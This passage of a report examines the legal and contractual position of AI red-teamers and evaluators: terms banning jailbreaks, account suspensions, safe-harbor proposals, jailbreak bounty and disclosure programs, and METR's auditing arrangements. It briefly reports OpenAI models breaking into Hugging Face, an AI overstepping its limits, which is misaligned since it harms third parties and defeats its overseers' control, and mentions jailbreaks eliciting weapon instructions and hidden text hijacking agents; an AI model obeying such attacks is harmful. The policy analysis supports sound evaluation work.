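In 59 of the 86 contracts, users also had to pay the provider's lawyers' fees in some situations, usually if the user broke the terms. OpenAI's clause is limited to third-party claims and applies only to businesses and organizations, which could include a nonprofit evaluator but not a lone researcher. Anthropic's clause applies to individuals and mentions losses from an "alleged breach". California courts usually read such clauses as covering claims by third parties, so Anthropic might not be able to use its clause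 to recover the cost of suing a user.

### Restrictions on ordinary research

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the rules that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had published by November 2025. They started with Anthropic's terms, which were the most extensive, looked for equivalents of each clause in the other companies' terms and sorted the clauses into 15 categories. Anthropic had rules in all 15, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in 8 and xAI in 7. All five companies banned abuse of their platforms, and the researchers concluded that the terms prohibit studies of how easily users can breach a model's guardrails.

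Some restrictions affect researchers who are not trying to break the models. Anthropic bans systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, which is a problem for psychologists who want to use Claude to study mood in social media posts. OpenAI bans using personal traits alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It also requires its approval for national security work, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting it. They propose adding a standard "Research Use" addendum to the terms, which would permit genuine research under ethical supervision.

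The study covers only the text of the contracts and included no interviews with researchers, so it cannot show how many projects the terms have stopped. A banned use may also go unpunished, since the developer decides when to enforce its terms. In early January 2026, people were using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of women and children. The company's terms prohibited such images of children, and it had said it would suspend the users responsible, but Davidson and colleagues wrote that nothing had yet stopped them.

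*Terms of (Ab)Use*, a paper from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, applied the same list of questions to the European consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and ChatGPT. All six sets of terms allowed the company to suspend or terminate the service after a violation. None explained how serious a violation had to be, or which violations would lead to suspension rather than permanent closure. Mistral's terms also barred customers from reporting a "serious incident" to the authorities unless AI law required it, which could stop an evaluator from telling a regulator about a dangerous failure.

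Both teams had trouble telling which Google rules applied to Gemini. AIAL recorded Gemini as the only service of the six without an explicit ban on jailbreaking, although Google's general terms mention the practice by name. If specialists can miss a rule like this, an evaluator may break it without knowing.

### Why developers close accounts instead of suing

A developer can close an account with only a decision by an employee or an automated system, whereas to win damages for breach of contract it would have to file a complaint, prove a loss and hand over internal documents in discovery. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, allows the company to warn a user, slow down or limit the service, or suspend or terminate access if it suspects that the user "may have violated" the policy.

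The researcher bears nearly all the loss. Anthropic does not refund a subscription it ends for a violation, and it may delete the user's conversations. A researcher who has not saved them elsewhere could lose the evidence for a finding. Without an account, the researcher also cannot check whether the developer has fixed the problem or whether the next version of the model has it. Researchers who also use the service for programming or writing lose access for that work too.

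OpenAI and Anthropic let users appeal an account closure, but their terms do not promise a deadline, a detailed explanation or a reviewer from outside the company. In the terms AIAL studied, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offered some human involvement in decisions to suspend or terminate an account, but DeepSeek and Mistral did not. To go beyond an appeal, a researcher would have to bring a legal claim, which the liability caps make nearly worthless.

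Secretly limiting the service could do more damage than closing an evaluator's account, because an evaluator who unknowingly tests a weakened model may publish wrong results. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew a policy under which it would have restricted the use of Claude for AI research without telling the users affected. Its stated reason was that Claude was becoming very effective at speeding up AI research. Will Brown, research lead at the AI startup Prime Intellect, said in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that developers would not have known whether they were breaking the rules, and that the policy could have hindered outside evaluators.

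### Reid Southen and other cases

Reid Southen is a concept artist who has worked on major films. In December 2023, he found that the image generator Midjourney could produce near copies of film frames, sometimes from prompts that did not name the film. After he posted the results online, Midjourney closed his account and did not refund his subscription. He opened another account and reported more results. Midjourney closed that account too, and banned the ones he opened later to finish the project.

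Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the tests and the bans in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, a January 2024 article in IEEE Spectrum. They reported that Midjourney had also changed its terms shortly before Christmas to forbid users from trying to violate other people's intellectual property, and that it threatened violators with legal action or a permanent ban. Marcus and Southen objected that the rule could discourage red teaming. They inferred the reason for the bans from their timing, so Midjourney may have had a different reason.

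Under *Power Ventures*, the new accounts also increased Southen's legal risk. Disney and Universal, which own the films and can pay for a long lawsuit, sued Midjourney over similar images in June 2025. Southen had found the same problem 18 months earlier but could not keep a Midjourney account.

Most suspensions leave no public record because the developer notifies only the account holder. Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's bug-bounty program for generative AI, posted publicly in September 2024 that OpenAI had emailed him a warning after he tried to jailbreak its models. At the time, OpenAI was threatening to cut off users who probed the hidden reasoning of its new o1 model. The company had said it hid the reasoning partly to protect its competitive advantage, so the rule was not only about safety.

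A large company can negotiate after losing access, but an independent evaluator has no model of its own to offer in return. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude and said that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using its coding tools. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' models was normal and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's. Anthropic then said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

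### Telling a tester from an attacker

Developers have a good reason to ban jailbreaking. If someone asks a chatbot in twenty different ways for instructions to make a nerve agent, the company sees the same messages whether the person wants to publish a safety report or make the weapon, and waiting to find out could be dangerous. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes governments and commercial firms that used Claude to run networks of fake accounts, and says the company based some of its new rules on such cases.

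The technical safeguards are also weak. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* cites research in which customization costing less than a dollar removed the safety guardrails from a version of ChatGPT. A developer that cannot reliably prevent misuse has to watch for it and ban the users responsible, and an exception for anyone who claims to be a researcher would be easy to abuse.

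But bans affect researchers more than attackers. An attacker can open a new account under a false name, while a researcher usually publishes under a real name and may have an employer that insists on following the terms. The same article warns that the rules may discourage good-faith research without stopping people who act in bad faith.

Identifying testers in advance would help. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already lets security professionals apply for looser restrictions. A technical safe harbor, under which a developer commits not to suspend good-faith researchers, would extend that idea to research on the models themselves. But advance approval has a drawback for independent evaluators, because the company learns who is testing its model and can refuse.

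### Would a court enforce the terms?

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* argues that many of these rules would fail in court, though it accepts that most users of the big chatbots have a contract with the developer. Courts generally enforce terms that users had to click to accept. They are less consistent when a sign-in page says that using the service means accepting the terms, and they usually refuse to enforce terms that a visitor would have to search for.

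The article's main objection is that federal copyright law may override terms that forbid users to copy a model's output. Developers probably do not own a copyright in what their models write, and may not own one in the numbers that make up the model, so a developer that forbids copying the output is using a contract to create something like a copyright. Under a rule called preemption, federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright, and it can do so even if the material has no copyright protection.

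Federal appeals courts disagree on how far preemption applies to contracts. According to the article, it will probably be a serious obstacle for developers in the Second and Sixth Circuits and perhaps in the Ninth, but less of one in the Seventh. The ban on building competing models is the most vulnerable term because it restricts both copying and competition. California law voids most agreements not to compete.

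This argument helps an evaluator less than it helps a startup, because a rule against bypassing safeguards restricts how someone uses the service, whether or not they copy the answers. The article says that narrow rules far removed from copying may survive. Some of its other arguments do not help evaluators with accounts. For example, Meta lost a contract claim against Bright Data, a company that had collected public posts from Facebook and Instagram, because Bright Data could collect them without logging in. An evaluator who has to log in to test a chatbot cannot use that defense.

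Contract claims have also succeeded where hacking claims failed. After the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA, a trial judge ruled in 2022 that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. hiQ had copied data commercially on a huge scale. A developer suing over a few hundred test prompts would have trouble proving a comparable loss.

As of 2025, according to the article, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms of use for a model. X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate did include a contract claim, but it concerned research on X's social network. The article also says its two authors have personally seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. Such threats can work even if the legal claim is weak.

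### When the contract claim is weak but the account is closed

If a court refused to enforce the ban on jailbreaking, the evaluator would not have to pay damages, but the developer could still close the account, because a company is generally free to choose its customers. Anthropic's terms allow it to end a subscription for any reason if it refunds the unused part. The evaluator would then have to sue to get the account back.

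Few legal claims would force a company to reopen an account. In 2020 a judge rejected hiQ's argument that LinkedIn had violated antitrust law by refusing it access to data. A company is more exposed to an antitrust claim if it makes its customers promise not to compete with it, but such a claim helps a rival, not an evaluator who only wants to publish a report.

Because the contract claim is weak, an evaluator who has finished a test has a reason not to withdraw the report when the developer threatens to sue. If a user posts a chatbot's answers online, a researcher who never accepted the terms can also analyze them without being bound by the user's contract. That approach works for studies of what a chatbot has already said, such as whether it gives biased advice, but not for a new attack that someone has to try on the live system.

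Models that anyone can download are easier to study because the developer cannot switch off a copy on the researcher's own computer. If Meta wanted to stop a test of Llama 3.2, it would have to go to court to enforce the license. Evaluators of closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have to get the developer's permission or risk having their accounts closed.

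## What would a safe harbor for AI red teamers protect, and who has adopted one?

Many software companies publish a legal safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue people who look for security flaws in their products, as long as those people follow stated rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers make the same promise to anyone who tests a model in good faith for harmful behavior of any kind. It also proposes a technical safe harbor, so that developers would not stop the tests by closing testers' accounts.

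The 23 authors included specialists in red teaming, security and law, as well as Reid Southen, the artist whose accounts Midjourney had closed. In March 2024, they published the proposal along with an open letter to AI companies. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by six of the authors.

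### The evidence for the proposal

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and OpenAI. All seven had rules on acceptable use, but only Anthropic and OpenAI explained in any detail how they enforced them. Only Google and Inflection gave users some justification for blocking a request, and only Inflection, Midjourney and OpenAI had an appeals process.

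Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI already had safe harbors for security research. These covered research into conventional flaws, such as a way into someone else's account, but not into a chatbot that produced hate speech. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. In a summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, some of the paper's authors noted that Cohere allowed adversarial testing if researchers reported the results, but made no explicit legal promise.

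"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" also draws on informal discussions with the authors' colleagues. Some researchers had delayed their work or chosen less sensitive topics, for example by testing text instead of images. Some shared their findings only with close contacts because they were unsure what they could publish. There was a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's access programs. The authors knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at Anthropic, Inflection, Midjourney and OpenAI, most often at Midjourney.

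These discussions were not a survey. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that they had heard only from people who chose to do safety research, so they may have missed the people the rules deterred most. They also withheld the details of most suspensions to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders cannot check whether the companies had other reasons for them. The policy comparison is easier to verify, but a strict rule may have little effect if the company rarely applies it, and they described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

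### What each side would promise

The proposal contains four legal commitments and four technical ones:

| Type | The company would promise | Effect for the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | To make no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for getting past its protective measures | No risk of statutory damages for each prompt |
| Legal | To treat the research as authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws | No dispute with the company over authorization |
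| Legal | To waive any terms of service that forbid the research, for that purpose only | No claim for breach of contract, usually the company's strongest |
| Legal | To take steps to make the researcher's good faith known if someone else brings legal action | Evidence for the defense, but no money for it |
| Technical | Not to limit research because it may be against the company's interests | Embarrassing results are no reason to close an account |
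| Technical | To run an access program with independent, transparent and timely review | Getting access depends less on personal contacts |
| Technical | To offer a transparent appeal when it restricts an account | The company has to explain its decision |
| Technical | To reinstate accounts if it finds that it penalized good-faith research | The project can continue |

In return, researchers would test only systems the company had opened to research. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publishing them would be illegal. They would avoid disrupting the service, destroying data or harming other users. A researcher who came across another person's data would have to stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies.

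The proposed safe harbor extends the Justice Department's definition of good faith, which covers only research on security flaws, to research on any behavior that a company's usage policy normally forbids. A test for racial bias or dangerous medical advice would therefore qualify.

The most important condition of the legal safe harbor, according to "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming," is that the company must not have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith. A company with that power could withdraw protection from the researchers whose findings embarrassed it most. Under the proposal, a researcher sued by the company could show a court that she had followed the rules.

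A technical safe harbor is harder to design because the company has to distinguish researchers from attackers while they are still sending prompts. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" suggested letting universities and nonprofits approve researchers. Each organization would receive its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Companies that refused to share this control could instead promise suspended researchers an appeal to independent reviewers.

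An appendix combines the two ideas. Researchers would register their plans in advance, and if the company's systems flagged an account, its staff would check whether the account belonged to a recognized research institution, whether the prompts matched the registered plan, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules before deciding what to do. Southen, an independent artist, would have had trouble meeting the institution requirement. The legal safe harbor has no such requirement because it depends only on researchers' conduct.

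### From the first prompt to publication

Suppose a university researcher wants to measure how often a chatbot will write threats against election officials, which the company's usage policy forbids. She first registers her name, access key, university, topic and dates. The company cannot refuse her just because the results might look bad.

Suppose a university researcher registers a test plan with an AI company. She sends 500 prompts, and an automated filter flags her account. Under ordinary terms of service, the company could close it immediately. With a technical safe harbor, an employee finds her registration, sees that the prompts fit the plan and leaves the account open. If the company still has concerns and suspends her, it tells her university why, and she can appeal.

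If one of the answers contains what looks like another customer's phone number, she has to stop, report it and delete her copies. She would lose the protection if she sent more prompts to see how many numbers she could collect, even if she only wanted to measure the problem.

She reports to the company that the chatbot wrote threats in 60 of the 500 tests. After 90 days she publishes this result with a general description of her method, but not the prompts that worked. The company has given up its right to sue her for hacking, bypassing its safeguards or breach of contract, but the customer whose phone number appeared could still sue her. If he did, the company's only obligation would be to confirm that she had been doing research.

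The protection would be less certain if the company accused her of keeping a copy of the phone number. She might then have to pay for discovery to prove she had followed the rules, so a legal safe harbor saves a researcher the most money when both sides agree on what happened.

### Partial adoption

OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal in January 2024 and, before the proposal was public, extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest of the seven policies to a full legal safe harbor, but were unsure which activities it covered. The word "academic", for instance, might exclude journalists or artists.

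In a February 2025 brief, Stanford HAI still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, though it relied on the 2024 comparison rather than a new check of every policy. It also noted that many prominent AI companies had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

Many of the same researchers then addressed what should happen after someone finds a flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programs that cover AI behavior and protect the people who report it, and a shared system for sending each report to every developer with the same problem. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (programs that reward people for reporting flaws), says its safe harbor follows this paper's recommendations, among others.

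HackerOne (2026) launched its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* in January for its customers to adopt. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue or report good-faith researchers, and exempts them from terms of service that would interfere with their work. Good-faith research includes testing for an "unintended outcome", so it does not have to concern security. The definition may exclude anyone who withholds findings to get paid or who copies a model to build a competing product.

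HackerOne's guidance also addresses the problem of sole discretion. If the company and the researcher disagree about good faith, they should look to common best practices, and the company may not remove the protection retroactively. But the guidance names no one to settle a continuing disagreement. The statement also includes no promise not to suspend researchers' accounts, although a company that had waived a rule would find it awkward to suspend someone for breaking it.

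A company could adopt HackerOne's safe-harbor statement, display the badge, and still leave its chatbot out of its program, because the statement does not change which systems the program covers.

It is unclear which companies have adopted the framework. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs as customers but names no company that has adopted the AI safe harbor. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* names none either, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to its request for comment. In May 2026, the entry for the AI safe harbor in the public record of Anthropic's bug bounty was blank, which may only mean that nobody had filled it in. The program's rules contain Anthropic's own safe harbor, which has different terms.

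In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that are not security flaws in the usual sense. It pays, for example, for reports of hidden text that reliably hijacks a user's AI agent and of answers that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning. The program excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI covers in periodic private campaigns that researchers must apply to join. The announcement does not promise that OpenAI will refrain from suing researchers or suspending their accounts.

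Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel for reporting jailbreaks in the summer of 2026, after the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of the model's cyber capabilities. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the channel's terms. Anyone can report a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they agree on timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

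Anthropic also published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The level depends on four scores, which measure how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find it. Anthropic may raise the resulting level but not lower it, which limits its ability to play down a serious report, although it still assigns the four scores itself.

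### Secrecy, excluded reports and severity grades

In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI business excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programs they had. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a nonprofit that supports AI safety research, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several frontier developers.

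In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the address xAI gave for safety problems to report a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave also tried the feedback buttons in Google's product, but found no way to describe a method and no confirmation that anyone had received the report. Google says a disclosure program is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines.

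OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, but researchers have to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty Program offers up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that reliably extracts detailed information about biological threats. Participants may say that the program exists and that they belong to it, but they may never disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's consent. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

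These agreements can leave a researcher in a worse legal position than ordinary terms of service, because it is much easier to prove that she published something she agreed to keep secret than that a few test prompts caused harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the agreements do not clearly allow her to warn another developer whose model has the same flaw.

| Program | Jailbreaks | Stated promise not to sue | Publication |
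|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | Included | Yes | After an agreed period, usually 90 days |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Included if the program covers the AI system | Yes | Depends on the program |
| Anthropic's general bug bounty | Excluded | Yes, if Anthropic decides that the researcher acted in good faith | After Anthropic's written confirmation |
| Anthropic's biological program | Included, for accepted applicants | None in the published description | Only with Anthropic's consent |
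| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak program | Included, for Fable 5 | None in the announcement | After agreeing on the timing |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Excluded | None in the announcement | Not covered in the announcement |

The developers also decide how serious a jailbreak is, often using criteria they do not publish. Anthropic pays according to an internal rubric at its "sole criteria and discretion". A company that advertises the strength of its safeguards has a reason to rate jailbreaks as less serious. Gleave's experience suggests that a good reputation helps only a little. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute its severity ratings, set their own deadlines for fixes and do not guarantee they will act on a finding.

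Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that some developers ignore reports because a record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence later. They offer no direct evidence of this motive, and an understaffed safety team would explain an ignored report just as well. But developers do care about liability. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then retreated from that position after public criticism.

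The account comes from two people who test models for a living and would benefit from better channels. Its claims about secrecy and excluded reports match the companies' published rules, but those about unanswered messages and disputed grades come from the testers' own experience. No one has counted how often other researchers have had the same problems.

They want developers to publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and write narrower NDAs. In the longer term, an independent organization would receive the reports, grade them, notify every affected developer and arrange publication after a fix. The CERT Coordination Center has done much of this work for ordinary software since 1988.

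In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's process. Researchers who use it don't have to find the right contact at each company. Developers can still ignore the reports, and they keep their right to sue.

### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

Former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup valued at $1.4 billion. In October 2026, the company said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarizes the Washington Post's report. The agents got in through other companies' business software and reached salaries, meeting transcripts and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered some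 of its sales, human resources and IT systems, but not users' conversations, source code or model weights.

Cathedral had acted under Anthropic's bug bounty, and the companies disagreed about whether it had followed the rules. Anthropic said Cathedral had not disclosed everything it did inside the systems and had exaggerated the danger to national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to an absolute minimum, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's request. He said the researchers had found a significant problem, but this does not settle whether they followed the rules.

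Anthropic's rules as of May 2026 told researchers not to exploit a flaw more than they needed to prove it existed. Researchers also had to avoid using or keeping any data, and to report any they accessed by accident. People can disagree in good faith about how many files someone must open to prove that a flaw exposes salaries. The rules also asked researchers not to tell third parties about a vulnerability without Anthropic's written permission. The Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report, but neither Yildirim nor 凤凰网 mentions whether Anthropic had agreed to that.

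Longpre and colleagues had warned about this kind of disagreement. Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether researchers had acted in good faith, and it promised not to sue only those who had kept to the policy "in our sole determination". If Anthropic decided that Cathedral had broken the rules, Cathedral would lose its protection under the policy's wording. A court could still ask whether Anthropic had used its discretion honestly, because California law implies a duty of good faith in contracts, but Cathedral would have to pay lawyers to make that argument.

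Neither report mentions a lawsuit. Cathedral has raised $160 million and could pay for a long one, unlike most researchers facing the same accusation. Although the dispute concerned Anthropic's office systems rather than its models, a disagreement over a jailbreak would cause the same difficulty under any program in which the developer decides who followed the rules.

### Objections to a safe harbor

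An attacker could pretend to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply, in their summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that protection depends on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who used a chatbot's answers to break into a hospital's network, or who never reported the flaw, would get no protection. This answer works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, because an attacker whose account stays open for another day may do harm that no later decision can undo. Registering researchers would help, although an attacker might steal a registered researcher's key. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that these tradeoffs need more study.

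Even a researcher who follows every rule could publish something dangerous. A 90-day wait gives the developer time to fix a flaw and prevents it from keeping a report secret forever by ignoring it, but some flaws may take longer to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore let researchers publish only a general description after the wait, without the full prompts or harmful answers, so that readers would learn that the safeguards had failed but could not repeat the test. Researchers could still inform governments and other affected developers.

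A developer's promise does not bind prosecutors or third parties with legal claims. Longpre and colleagues conceded this and wrote that protection from criminal charges may require a statute. Some tests would remain crimes whatever the developer promised, because in some places it is illegal to generate certain images, even to find out whether a model will produce them.

The promise may still help in a criminal case under the CFAA, because authorizing a test removes the basis for the charge. But a developer can authorize access only to its own systems, so in the Cathedral case, Anthropic could not give permission on behalf of the companies that made the business software.

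Companies can also withdraw their promises. Anthropic reserves the right to change its policy at any time, but the old version still covers flaws already reported. HackerOne's statement covers research reported while the program is active, and once a company has adopted it, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off. These terms protect work in progress less than reported work, so a researcher six months into a one-year study could lose the protection before she had anything to report. American courts sometimes enforce a promise that a person reasonably relied on, but she might have to go to court to find out whether they would enforce this one.

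### Laws that would protect researchers

A statute would prevent developers from withdrawing the protection and could also bind prosecutors and third parties. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research. No legislature is publicly known to have passed a safe harbor for AI red teaming, and whether any has considered a bill since then is unconfirmed. HackerOne's list of the recommendations behind its 2026 framework includes a senator's letter to the Copyright Office, the request for a copyright exemption and two proposals by researchers, but no bill.

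Lawmakers have gone further in the related field of social media research. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which US senators introduced in 2022 and again in 2023, would have protected researchers who collected public data from platforms if they followed certain privacy rules. Neither version became law.

Belgium has had a statutory safe harbor for security research since February 2023. People may look for flaws in an organization's systems without its permission if they do no more than necessary, report what they find to the organization and the national cybersecurity center, and publish only with the center's agreement. The center, rather than the company whose product has the flaw, therefore controls publication. Like the Justice Department's policy, the law covers security vulnerabilities, so it may not protect tests for biased or otherwise harmful answers.

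## What can an auditor working with a developer enforce?

A developer that invites an auditor in cannot easily accuse the auditor of hacking, and the auditor sees far more than someone who types prompts into a public chatbot. But the auditor depends on the developer for access, often for payment, and usually for its next job. Its contract largely determines how much independence it keeps.

METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, says on its website that it is funded mostly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, but uses a lot of free model access from them. METR (2026) estimated that it had used about $400,000 of free credits for its August 2026 report on OpenAI models that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI could make a similar investigation unaffordable by charging for those credits.

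In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements, so evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators use Anthropic's equipment and work in its offices. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, the evaluators would lose all access, just as a researcher does when a developer closes their account.

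Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Despite these ties, METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

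### What evaluators have revealed about their terms

No complete contract between a frontier developer and a safety evaluator is publicly known, but evaluators have described some of the terms. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR did not regard its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits, partly because it did them all under a nondisclosure agreement. Later arrangements required METR to submit certain reports to the companies for approval.

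METR had more freedom in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. But each company could redact nonpublic information about itself. Each could also withdraw silently at any point before it approved such information for publication, so a company that disliked the private findings could have left without readers knowing it had taken part.

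METR openly explained these concessions. Its work relies on good relationships with the companies, which affected the pilot's design and which redactions it contested. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stood by its conclusions, but another evaluator with the same evidence and no need for future access might have written a harsher report.

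Limits on access can constrain an auditor as much as limits on publication. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI set the dates they would examine, and its own investigation and planned fixes were outside the scope.

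Confidentiality obligations continue after the evaluators leave. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they discuss it by codename.

Evaluators have disclosed almost nothing about indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses from certain claims), liability caps or where the parties would settle a dispute. These clauses could matter more to an evaluator than to a developer, because a $5 million judgment would be a minor expense for Google but could close a nonprofit. Private arbitration, which is often confidential, could also deprive an evaluator of publicity, its main source of influence. Negotiating the terms also takes specialist help. METR hired an outside law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), to advise on the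 structure of the pilot and negotiate its agreements.

### Which promises are worth suing over?

Suppose a developer promises an evaluator three months of access but ends it after one. The evaluator sues for breach of contract and recovers the $150,000 it had spent on staff. If the suit costs $250,000 and each side pays its own lawyers, the evaluator ends up $100,000 worse off than if it had not sued. It could instead ask for a court order restoring access, but judges rarely force two organizations to keep working together, and the developer might replace the model before the judge rules.

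| Clause | What an evaluator could claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The unpaid fee | A nonprofit like METR charges none, and a commercial firm could lose its next contract |
| Access | The cost of interrupted work, or an order restoring access | The contract may let the developer end the work at any time |
| Publication | A ruling that the developer had no right to redact a passage | A right to redact anything nonpublic is hard to exceed |
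| Indemnity | Repayment of what the evaluator owes to an injured outsider | The developer must have agreed to it beforehand |

A claim for an unpaid fee is the easiest to win because the contract states the amount. Other claims require the auditor to prove a loss or show that the developer misused a broad power. Suing also gives other developers a reason to hire a different auditor.

The right to publish is more useful because an evaluator can exercise it without going to court. Under the terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR told readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove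 information that could speed up other developers. Readers still could not check the evidence, but they knew to be cautious, and Anthropic would have had to sue if it wanted to challenge METR's statement.

A silent exit clause removes this advantage by barring the evaluator from revealing even that the developer withdrew. This probably reduces most evaluators' independence more than a low cap on the damages they could claim.

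Developers have stronger grounds to sue. An evaluator that publishes a confidential document has clearly broken its agreement, and the developer could also sue for theft of trade secrets, which can cost far more to defend against than a copyright claim. Federal law protects people who confidentially give a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That protection would not clearly cover someone who reported a danger that involved no violation of law, or who gave the secret to a journalist.

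Secrecy agreements do not bind courts. A third party suing the developer might subpoena the evaluator's notes, and the evaluator would have to pay someone to respond. Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts require evaluators to notify the developer of a subpoena, where the law allows, and to seek confidential treatment of the material. They acknowledge that the risk of a subpoena may discourage developers from sharing incident reports and board minutes.

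### What the auditing proposals borrow from accountants

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) and a paper by Charnock and colleagues both aim to make evaluators less dependent on developers' goodwill. The first covers audits of a developer's whole approach to safety and security. The second, narrower paper covers evaluators who work inside the company. Several of the first paper's authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the problems well but would also benefit from demand for audits.

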